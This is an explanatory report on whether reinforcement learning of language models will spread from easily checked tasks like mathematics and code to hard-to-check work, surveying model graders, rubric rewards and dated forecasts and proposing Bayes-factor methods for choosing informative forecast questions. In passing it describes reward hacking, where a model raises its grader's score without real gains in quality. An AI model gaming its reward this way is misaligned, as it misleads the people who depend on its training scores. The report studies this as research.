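# Forecasts to the end of 2028 that could show whether AI training spreads beyond easily checked tasks

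## What makes a task trainable, and the two views of what comes next

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, an outside check scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make whatever earned a high score more likely. Since 2024, AI companies have used this method heavily on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have used it most on mathematics and programming, the fields where the models have improved fastest.

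In both fields a program can check the work, either by comparing a final answer with the answer key or by running a piece of code and reporting whether it crashes. *Verifiable tasks* are those whose results a program can check quickly, cheaply and reliably, or compare with a known answer. Most professional work can't be checked this way. Nobody has a program that can tell a good legal memo from a merely plausible one, or a promising research plan from a weak one. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training will spread to such work anyway. Forecasts that resolve at the end of 2027 and 2028 could show who is closer to right, as long as forecasters pick the right questions.

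### Training with automatic checks

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of the procedure. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe it, training runs in a loop:

1. **Attempt.** The model receives a problem and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. It does this 16 times per problem, with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
2. **Score.** A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against test cases. In the simplest version a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
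3. **Reinforce.** The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.
4. **Repeat.** DeepSeek went through 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 problems in each.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one a push of −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets a bigger push of +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

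Nobody gave this model worked solutions during the run, but its accuracy on the AIME, an American contest for strong high school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The automatic check is what makes the scale possible. DeepSeek's run comes to more than five million attempts. At five minutes per attempt, human markers would have needed about 440,000 hours, or some 220 working years. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, makes the general point: with human marking, a model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay people to grade, and harder tasks need scarcer graders. With automatic marking, the main limit is computing power. (Toner works at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.)

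In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei breaks "easy to verify" into five properties, shown here for a programming task that comes with tests and for a patient's medical question.

| Wei's property | Code with a good set of tests | An answer to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once people accept the tests as the specification | Partly: doctors agree about clear emergencies and differ about much else |
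| Fast to verify: seconds per solution | Usually | No: a doctor needs minutes, and the patient's outcome may take weeks |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at once | Yes, on more computers | No, each answer needs a qualified reader |
| Low noise: the check tracks real quality | Mostly, though thin tests let bad code through | Weakly: doctors' ratings vary, and patients can recover after bad advice |
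| Continuous reward: solutions can go in order of merit | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Only roughly |

A right answer is not enough to make a task trainable, because the answer may be hard to check. Toner gives the example of whether a particular chemical reaction will produce a particular substance. The question has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A poem that must obey a list of constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy.

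Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but once somebody has written good tests, checking any number of solutions takes moments. More tasks can therefore become easy to check, but Wei's main evidence doesn't help much in judging how far this can go. He observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that people have proposed, and that most of them were easy to verify. But as he says himself, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record includes few tasks that are hard to check.

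### Replacing the test with a model grader

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* that automatic checks by fixed rules do not extend naturally to healthcare, law, business or engineering. The usual workaround is a *model grader*, a language model that scores another model's output. A model grader can score almost anything, but Toner says nothing guarantees that its scores will follow what people care about, whether that is the truth or an expert's opinion. It might still work on tasks it could not do well itself. Toner, for example, says she is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one.

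Developers can give the grader a checklist instead of asking for an overall impression. That produces a *rubric reward*: a training reward that a program computes from a written list of criteria, after a model grader has marked each one as met or unmet. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out, every criterion carries a weight, and

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

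In an invented example, a man writes that his calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight two days ago, and asks which stretches will help. The weights below come from Gunjal and colleagues, who used 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important points, 0.3 for optional points and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says this could be a blood clot and he should see a doctor today | 1.0 | met | met |
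| Tells him to call an ambulance if he has chest pain or trouble breathing | 1.0 | unmet | met |
| Asks about earlier clots, recent surgery and medication | 0.7 | met | unmet |
| Explains how a doctor would test for a clot | 0.3 | met | unmet |
| Avoids recommending massage or stretching | 0.9 | met | met |

Answer A earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.9 out of a possible 3.9, or 0.74. Answer B earns 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.9, so it also scores 0.74. The loop then runs as it does for mathematics and reinforces the two answers equally. A doctor might well object, because Answer A leaves out the one instruction that could save the man's life. Raising a weight could fix this rubric, but someone with medical knowledge would first have to notice the problem. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric, which a language model wrote from reference answers.

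An ordinary automatic test is a rubric with a single criterion, so training with rubrics looks like a natural extension of what already works. The method has spread quickly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and traces how rubrics, first used to evaluate models, became a source of training rewards.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model with rubrics and compared it with a copy whose grader simply gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of using the sum above. The same model graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers that grader marks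 highly. The researchers also found a gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which are scored against an answer key. The grader is less likely to explain that gain, but it is smaller and comes from a verifiable task.

In these forecasts, a task is *trainable* if more reinforcement learning on it yields gains that independent experts confirm. A higher score from the grader is not enough by itself, because of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its training score without raising the quality that the score should measure. To avoid this, DeepSeek's researchers refused to use model-based rewards for reasoning problems. They did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

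### Two questions, two views

Toner reduces the outlook to two questions. In which areas beyond mathematics and coding can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems? And how much will gains in the automatically graded areas improve performance in everything else?

Model graders are one possible answer to the first question. The second question is about *transfer*, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Toner gives plausible examples. If a model learns in mathematics to notice a mistake, back up and try again, or to split a problem into parts, those habits should be useful almost anywhere. The question is still open. MIT Technology Review treated it as the central one in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

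The two views are answers to Toner's first question. The *widening view* is that model graders will keep making more hard-to-check tasks trainable. The *stall view* is that this expansion will stop at tasks where model graders no longer track expert judgment.

Suppose a company trains a model to write business reports, using a model grader. During training, it tracks the grader's average score and the ratings of experienced editors who had no part in the training. On both views, the grader's average score rises. On the widening view, the editors' ratings rise with it, for reports now and for other kinds of work later. On the stall view, the editors' ratings level off at some point while the grader's score keeps rising.

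If by December 2027 editors prefer AI-written reports more often than they do today, that result would be consistent with both the widening view and the stall view. The improvement might have come by transfer from mathematics and coding, from pretraining (the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text), or from examples that human writers supplied. The widening view also requires that model graders caused the improvement.

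This confusion already happens with real products, such as Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it trained the tool by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner could not tell whether the company had found a way to grade such tasks at scale, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code had enabled the model to learn the new job with little practice. Large surveys of performance have the same limitation. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and found broad and continuous improvement. This is good evidence that AI is getting better at ordinary work, but it doesn't show why.

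Direct experiments have given conflicting results on how strongly training in one field transfers to others. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 points on a group of knowledge tests that included law, finance and medicine. The researchers then trained three copies of one small model, each on a single field, and the copy trained on mathematics got better at coding and worse on the knowledge tests. By contrast, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports improvement over the base model in nine of twelve pairings of a training field with a different test field, with mathematics the most useful field to train on. Hu and colleagues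 used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their law and medicine tests also have known answers, so even their result concerns transfer between subjects and provides little evidence about transfer from work that a program can check to work that it can't.

DeepSeek's published scores give some idea of how to separate the causes. Heavy training on reasoning problems raised its model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat answers, only from 50.1 to 55.8. The final stage, which added model-based rewards for general requests, raised it from 62.1 to 87.6. That looks much more like the widening view's mechanism than like transfer. But a language model also scores AlpacaEval, so we can't tell from these results whether an expert reader would have noticed the difference.

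Writing could lag far behind coding in 2028 even if the stall view is wrong. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because they want to automate their own research. Some of the lag could therefore come from neglect of writing. Coding also has an advantage unrelated to training. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) notes that an AI can write tests for its own code and keep fixing the code until it passes. The essay suggests that being able to check its own work on the job matters much more than whether developers could check that kind of work during training. If that's right, coding would stay well ahead of writing even if model graders were excellent.

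A middle position between the widening view and the stall view is that progress beyond easily checked tasks will be slower but won't stop. Toner took roughly this line in a later talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She expects AI to remain uneven, partly because it is hard to say what would count as a reward signal for business strategy or event planning, but she thinks many of the lagging skills are probably still improving. Redwood Research thinks AI's taste and judgment are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation it offers is that, outside the fields where companies do a lot of reinforcement learning, judgment improves mostly through pretraining, which advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. At that rate, such skills would improve about as much in the two years to the end of 2028 as AI in general does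 in eight to twelve months.

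## What each side has said it expects

The widening view and the stall view are neater than anything people have actually said. Many recorded predictions have no date, and several well-known skeptics hold a milder view than the stall view or are skeptical about something else. A prediction is firm if it has a deadline and if even someone who dislikes the answer could tell whether it came true. Few of the predictions below are firm. A vague one can still be useful if a forecaster adds the missing date or test, as long as the addition is clearly marked as the forecaster's.

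### The skeptics

Thane Ruthenis gives the purest version of the stall view in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about March 2025. He predicts that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He includes training with model graders, which he calls RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), and says it might help somewhat, but only as "a fixed-size improvement".

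Ruthenis allows for a fixed-size gain, but not one that keeps growing with more of the same training. Suppose experts compare AI-written reports with reports by human professionals, without knowing which is which. The *expert win rate* is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the AI's work, counting ties as half. In an invented example, a company starts training with a model grader, and the rate rises from 30% to 40%. That is consistent with Ruthenis's view. He rules out the next part of the widening story, in which doubling the same training raises the rate to 48% and doubling it again raises it to 55%. So one impressive jump in 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong. A forecaster would need at least three readings: one before the company started using the grader, one after, and one after a lot more of the same training.

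He set no date for any of this, and he wrote that if AI solves mathematics, that might invalidate his other predictions. He doubted it would happen, though he mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, by the end of 2025. That guess was too early, as Epoch didn't declare the hardest tier saturated until September 2026. Beating a benchmark isn't the same as solving mathematics, but his post doesn't define when mathematics would count as solved, so his defenders and critics can each interpret the exception in their own favor.

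One reader complained in the comments that the evidence Ruthenis would accept amounted to AGI having already arrived. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Another reader replied that AI would have to be close to AGI to pass the tests it still fails, so there may be no earlier warning. If that's right, the stall view is nearly untestable before 2029. The claim about fixed-size gains can be tested earlier, because expert win rates can level off or keep climbing long before AI is close to AGI.

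In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Taylor Gordon Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not be writing good books or well-respected articles, and that it won't write clever prose or come up with great business ideas "except by accident". That exception is a big loophole, because it is unclear whether one good story, picked by a human editor from a thousand that a model wrote, would count as an accident. A fair test would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and keep humans out of the choosing.

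Lunt thinks large language models have the wrong internal structure for what he calls deep thinking, where the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. His reasons also have little to do with graders, so he expects a plateau nearly everywhere, including in software, where he says AI won't substantially speed up projects or outperform a majority of coders. If coding improves quickly through 2027 while AI prose stays dull, that would support the stall view and count against half of Lunt's list. If both level off, Lunt's forecast would be right, but the stall view would gain very little support, since unreliable graders can't explain why coding stopped improving.

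Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who is often cited as a skeptic in this debate, makes a weaker claim than that label suggests. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes a rule from an earlier essay of his: "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". The rule concerns the order in which AI takes over tasks and has no endpoint or deadline. It would still hold if AI's writing improved every year until 2035 but always lagged behind its coding. Contradicting it would require evidence that AI had improved as quickly at hard-to-check work as at coding over a long period.

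The Decoder notes that OpenAI was rumored in the summer of 2025 to have a "universal verifier", which would have let reinforcement learning work in every field, but that nothing concrete had shipped by about April 2026. This supports the stall view only slightly, because a company could use such a grader in training for years without announcing it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is skeptical for a different reason. He thinks AI lacks *continual learning*, the ability to pick up skills on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel agrees that somebody could do it, but he argues that nobody will build a separate training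 pipeline for every small task in every lab, and that human workers don't need one.

Patel would not be surprised if the list of trainable tasks kept growing, but he doesn't think a longer list would let AI do a worker's whole job. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but won't have automated all knowledge work. He thinks matching humans at continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years. These expectations are compatible with most of what would have to happen by the end of 2028 for the widening view to be right.

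### Anthropic's curve and Toby Ord's objection

The most direct clash between the two views began on 4 June 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that help to build their successors. The essay describes three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data can't produce good judgment. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely. It says that "every capability we can measure", including those that feel "squishier", has followed the same curve so far, and that the curve hasn't bent.

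The philosopher Toby Ord disputes this. In outline, he expects performance on hard-to-verify tasks to plateau at a lower level.

A lower plateau is compatible with everything Anthropic reports, because two S-shaped curves with different ceilings can look the same for years. In an invented example, coding is heading for a 95% success rate and writing for only 60%, but both scored 10% in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 35% in 2026. If each follows a standard logistic curve, coding would reach about 54% in 2027 and writing about 47%, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. In 2028 they would reach about 71% and 54%, a gap that is much easier to detect. With numbers like these, a forecast that resolves at the end of 2027 could easily come too early to settle the argument.

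What has Anthropic measured, then, that counts as squishy? It gives three results:

- **Open-ended coding problems.** Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded.
- **Code quality.** Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, although they don't all agree.
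- **Choosing the next step in research.** Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time, or roughly 83 wins instead of 66. The judge was another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out.

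All three results come from software and AI research, so they are not direct evidence about novels, medical advice or legal briefs. Even for the open-ended coding problems, solutions are often easy to check. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting. Finding the setting was hard, but anyone could see whether the crashes stopped. For the research result, Anthropic says it deliberately picked moments when the human had done badly.

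The bigger weakness is that in two of the three results, a Claude model judged whether Claude had done well, and people who hold the stall view doubt exactly such judgments. The judgments may still be right, and the third result, which rests on human opinion, also shows improvement. But Ord and Anthropic can't settle their disagreement with more data of this kind. They would need blind ratings from human experts in fields other than software, collected over several years.

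Anthropic forecasts in the essay that, if the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within AI's reach in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. But these forecasts extend a trend in software tasks, so Ord could accept them without changing his position. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Axios that AI progress "is going to speed up in coming years" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026), but that is too vague to resolve as a forecast.

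Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing on every kind of task. Patel cites Ord's estimate that total computing for reinforcement learning would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold to give a boost comparable to one GPT generation. If that estimate is right, progress in coding should slow too, so a general slowdown would support Ord's argument but not the stall view.

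### Amodei, AI 2027 and other optimists

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more cautious about hard-to-check work than his company's essay. In a February 2026 interview, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected AI to handle coding from end to end in one or two years. He said his remaining doubt was about planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing method), and writing a novel, though he was "almost certain" there was a reliable path to those as well.

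Patel pressed him on why verification should matter so much if the models really generalize. Amodei answered that Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. In the scenario where he is wrong, AI does all the verifiable tasks and many of the skills carry over, but some of the unverifiable tasks stay out of reach. This scenario is close to the middle position between the two views.

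Amodei compares reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. Models trained on a narrow kind of text did poorly on other kinds, and they became general only when trained on a broad sweep of the internet. He expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. His argument is mostly about transfer. He lists subjective rewards among the objectives that can scale, but his case doesn't depend on graders that can recognize a good novel. If a model writes a fine novel in 2028, that would therefore prove Amodei right but might not support the widening view.

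His company once said something much firmer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The description comes from an essay of Amodei's and includes writing "extremely good novels". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into something that can fail. It proposes to call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems plainly can't do the following:

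- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help;
- do the same for the remote part of scientific research at a typical company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- automate the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. It also treats Anthropic's confidence as roughly 50%, since the company's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could". A forecast made at 50% should fail half the time, so one failure wouldn't be damning. The test also no longer includes the novels, which is a more serious problem for this report. If AI misses all three criteria in July 2027 because it still struggles with large engineering projects, that would be no evidence about graders.

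Only *AI 2027* describes the mechanism behind the widening view. In this scenario, published in 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, models become good enough in early 2027 at verifying subjective work, such as the quality of a finished document, that developers can train on it much as they already did on mathematics and code. An outsider could test this by checking whether model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, and whether they still do after a model has been trained to score well with them. The scenario's dates aren't firm, and its writers have since judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace they expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). At that pace, the step set in early 2027 would slip to about early 2028, still within the period these forecasts cover.

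On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* says that a summary of the exchange circulating on X listed writing, research and legal work among the fields he meant. The claim is firm and very easy to refute, since one digital task at which the best humans still win would be enough. That also makes it nearly useless for separating the two views, because almost everyone who expects training to spread beyond easily checked tasks could see Musk's prediction fail without changing their minds.

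Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a vaguer version of this forecast in 2026. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said he expects AI to manage almost any intellectual task on a computer "within the next couple years", though its abilities will still be uneven. The forecast depends heavily on how "almost any" and "couple" are interpreted.

A writer at Epoch AI made a smaller but far more useful prediction, because it attaches probabilities and dates to a piece of professional writing, which almost nobody else has done. The task is to write an article for the institute, with two rounds of comments from staff, that is good enough for the writer to want to use. The writer gave AI a 5% chance of doing this by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. Another task on the same list, which anyone can check, was to move a finished article with its footnotes from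 Google Docs to Epoch's website and its Substack newsletter. The writer gave that a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. This forecaster therefore expects AI to write a usable article perhaps six months or so after it can do a fiddly clerical job, which is hard to reconcile with a strong stall view. The forecast is one person's opinion, and that person also decides what counts as usable.

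### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet, dated 30 December 2024, between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They describe four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as work for the most proficient humans. The last column below is not part of the bet.

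| Task | Level | Can someone check it easily? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | Mostly |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Mostly |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the New York Times, without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult | The facts, yes; the writing, no |
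| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | The citations, yes; the argument, no |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert | Largely, with good tests |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction | Most proficient | No |
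| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Most proficient | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Most proficient | Sometimes, after long experiments |
| Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify | Most proficient | Yes |

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. The judges have broad discretion and may take months, so the answer may not come until well into 2028. They will assess whether each task is feasible at modest cost, which the terms define as roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. AI can pass even if no company has tried the task. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. For books, screenplays and discoveries, there must be little or no human involvement.

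Four of the bet's ten tasks are writing, but only a win for Brundage would help much in deciding between the two views. He needs at least eight tasks, so he can't win without at least one of the Pulitzer book, the Oscar screenplay and the Nobel discovery. A win for him would seriously weaken the stall view, although if it came through the Nobel discovery, top-level writing might still be out of reach. Marcus could win even if AI did the other seven tasks, including writing excellent obituaries and legal briefs, so a win for him would be very weak evidence of a stall.

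Several tasks also measure quality and reliability together. A legal brief could be persuasive and still fail because it cites a case that doesn't exist. Anyone can find that fault by looking up the citation, so the failure wouldn't show whether graders can recognize a persuasive argument.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Both men have promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Without that promise, Brundage should accept those odds only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus and Brundage also warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds. At one point, 54 forecasters without a stake in the bet gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between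 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". He is one of the two parties, he didn't go through the tasks one by one, and only the panel's opinion counts. He had earlier allowed for more, writing that no system had solved more than four of the tasks in 2025, "or maybe any". Zero looks low for a list that includes answering questions about a novel. Still, with a year to go, Brundage needs one of the three hardest tasks, and no count quoted here suggests that AI is close to a Pulitzer.

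### What has already come due

Very few of these forecasts have resolved, and those that have barely bear on whether training spreads beyond easily checked tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count he was right, although he had chosen a threshold that was easy to meet. The same review marks as mostly false Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Ruthenis was early on FrontierMath, but that is a verifiable task. Anthropic's forecast of "late 2026" or "early 2027" is still open, with four weeks of 2026 left.

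In the table, "proposed" marks a test or deadline that the speaker did not set.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | What would count against it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | Model graders bring only a fixed-size gain on hard-to-check tasks | Expert win rates keep rising as companies add more grader-based training (proposed) | End of 2028 (proposed) |
| Lunt | 2025 | No clever prose, good books or well-respected articles, except by accident | Respected publications repeatedly accept openly AI-written work that no human selected from many attempts (proposed) | End of 2027 |
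| Karpathy | November 2025 | The more verifiable a task, the more amenable it is to automation | Experts find hard-to-check work improving as quickly as coding for two years (proposed) | End of 2028 (proposed) |
| Patel | December 2025 | Progress on continual learning, but not all knowledge work automated | AI learns unfamiliar jobs as readily as a new employee and takes over all knowledge work | 2030 |
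| Ord | June 2026 | Hard-to-verify tasks level off at a lower plateau | Blind expert ratings outside software keep climbing alongside coding (proposed) | End of 2028 (proposed) |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI, able to write extremely good novels | AI plainly can't automate AI research (Redwood Research's test), or critics find no AI novel extremely good (proposed) | Start of July 2027 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Every capability it can measure has followed the same curve | Experts' ratings level off while model graders' scores keep rising (proposed) | End of 2028 (proposed) |
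| Amodei | February 2026 | End-to-end coding in one or two years; 90% for "a country of geniuses" within ten | AI still can't do end-to-end coding; no such "country" exists | February 2028; early 2036 |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Models verify subjective work well enough for developers to train on it | Model graders still part from experts on points where experts agree with each other (proposed) | Early 2027, or about early 2028 at the slower pace |
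| Musk | August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | The best humans still win at one digital task | End of 2027 |
| Writer at Epoch AI | 2025–26 | 50% chance that AI writes a usable article | AI still falls far short at the deadline; a near miss would mean little | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Brundage, against Marcus | December 2024 | AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks | The judges accept seven or fewer | End of 2027, with a ruling possibly months later |

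## Choosing questions whose answers separate the two views

Musk's prediction and the Marcus–Brundage bet both have deadlines, but their most likely outcomes would barely change anyone's mind about the widening view or the stall view. A forecaster can spot this problem before forecasting starts by writing down how probable a "yes" would be if the widening view were true, and how probable if the stall view were true. If the two probabilities are close, the question can't separate the views.

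### Two numbers and what follows from them

The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable an outcome is under one view than under the other. A yes-or-no question has two of them:

Bayes factor of a yes = P(yes if widening) ÷ P(yes if stall)

Bayes factor of a no = P(no if widening) ÷ P(no if stall)

To update a belief, turn it into odds and multiply:

new odds on widening = old odds × Bayes factor

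Suppose AI's expert win rate for business reports, with experienced editors as the judges, is now 35%. The question is whether the rate will reach 45% by the end of 2028. Say a yes has a probability of 0.70 under the widening view and 0.25 under the stall view. (These figures are invented, like all the others in this example.)

With equal priors, each view starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A yes has a Bayes factor of 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8, so it raises the odds of the widening view to 2.8 to 1 and its probability to 2.8 ÷ 3.8, or 74%. A no has a Bayes factor of 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4, so it lowers the probability from 50% to 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%.

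Nobody knows beforehand which answer will come, so to judge the question itself we need an average over both. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For a belief held with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. The *expected information* of a question is the amount of uncertainty that its answer should remove on average:

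expected information = H(belief now) − [P(yes) × H(belief after a yes) + P(no) × H(belief after a no)]

In the example, each view currently has a 50% probability, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The overall probability of a yes is the average of the two views' probabilities, 0.70 and 0.25, which is 0.475. A yes would leave 0.83 bits of uncertainty and a no would leave 0.86, for a weighted average of 0.85. The answer therefore removes about 0.15 bits on average, or about 15% of what would be removed by learning for certain which view is right.

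Here is the same calculation for some other candidates, again from equal priors.

| Question, resolving by the end of 2028 (the bet: 2027) | P(yes), widening | P(yes), stall | Belief in widening after a yes | After a no | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert win rate for reports reaches 45% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 74% | 29% | 0.15 bits |
| It reaches 36% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 55% | 13% | 0.06 bits |
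| It reaches 65% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83% | 48% | 0.02 bits |
| The top score on a model-graded writing benchmark rises | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% | 0.02 bits |
| Brundage wins his bet with Marcus | 0.10 | 0.01 | 91% | 48% | 0.03 bits |

The top three rows use the same measure and editors but different thresholds. Almost everyone expects a yes at 36% and a no at 65%, so we would learn little from the likely answer in either case. Changing the threshold takes no extra effort, and the best of the three makes the question about seven times as informative as the worst.

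In the Brundage row, a yes would raise belief in the widening view from 50% to 91%, but on these numbers a yes has a probability of only about 5%. Otherwise, Marcus wins and belief falls to 48%.

The expected information is sensitive to the input probabilities, which are judgments. If people who hold the stall view put the probability of a 45% win rate at 0.40 instead of 0.25, the expected information falls from 0.15 bits to 0.07. It is therefore a good idea to get each side's number from people who hold that view before the question opens, so that neither side can decide afterwards that it had expected the result all along.

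The researcher also needs to ask what each person would expect if a given view were true, because an overall forecast allows for the chance that the person's preferred view is wrong. Suppose the forecast for the 45% threshold is 70% under the widening view and 25% under the other view. Someone who is 80% confident in the widening view should give an overall forecast of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 61%, and someone who is only 20% confident in it should say 34%. Dividing 61% by 34% would give an apparent Bayes factor of 1.8, but the correct figure is 70% divided by 25%, or 2.8.

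These two people would still disagree after the question resolved, even though they agree completely on what the answer means. A yes would move them from 80% and 20% to 92% and 41%, and a no would move them to 62% and 9%. Either way, the gap between them would shrink from 60 points to just over 50.

### Why most popular questions tell us so little

The benchmark question in the table is easy to forecast, but it's a poor test because both sides should expect a yes. A record score can't fall, so the answer is no only if two years pass without any model beating the old record. People who hold the stall view don't predict that, since they expect graders' scores to keep rising even after experts' ratings level off.

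Questions about leaderboard scores are popular because anyone can look up the scores, and they change often enough to keep people interested. Paying thirty editors to read reports, by contrast, is slow and expensive.

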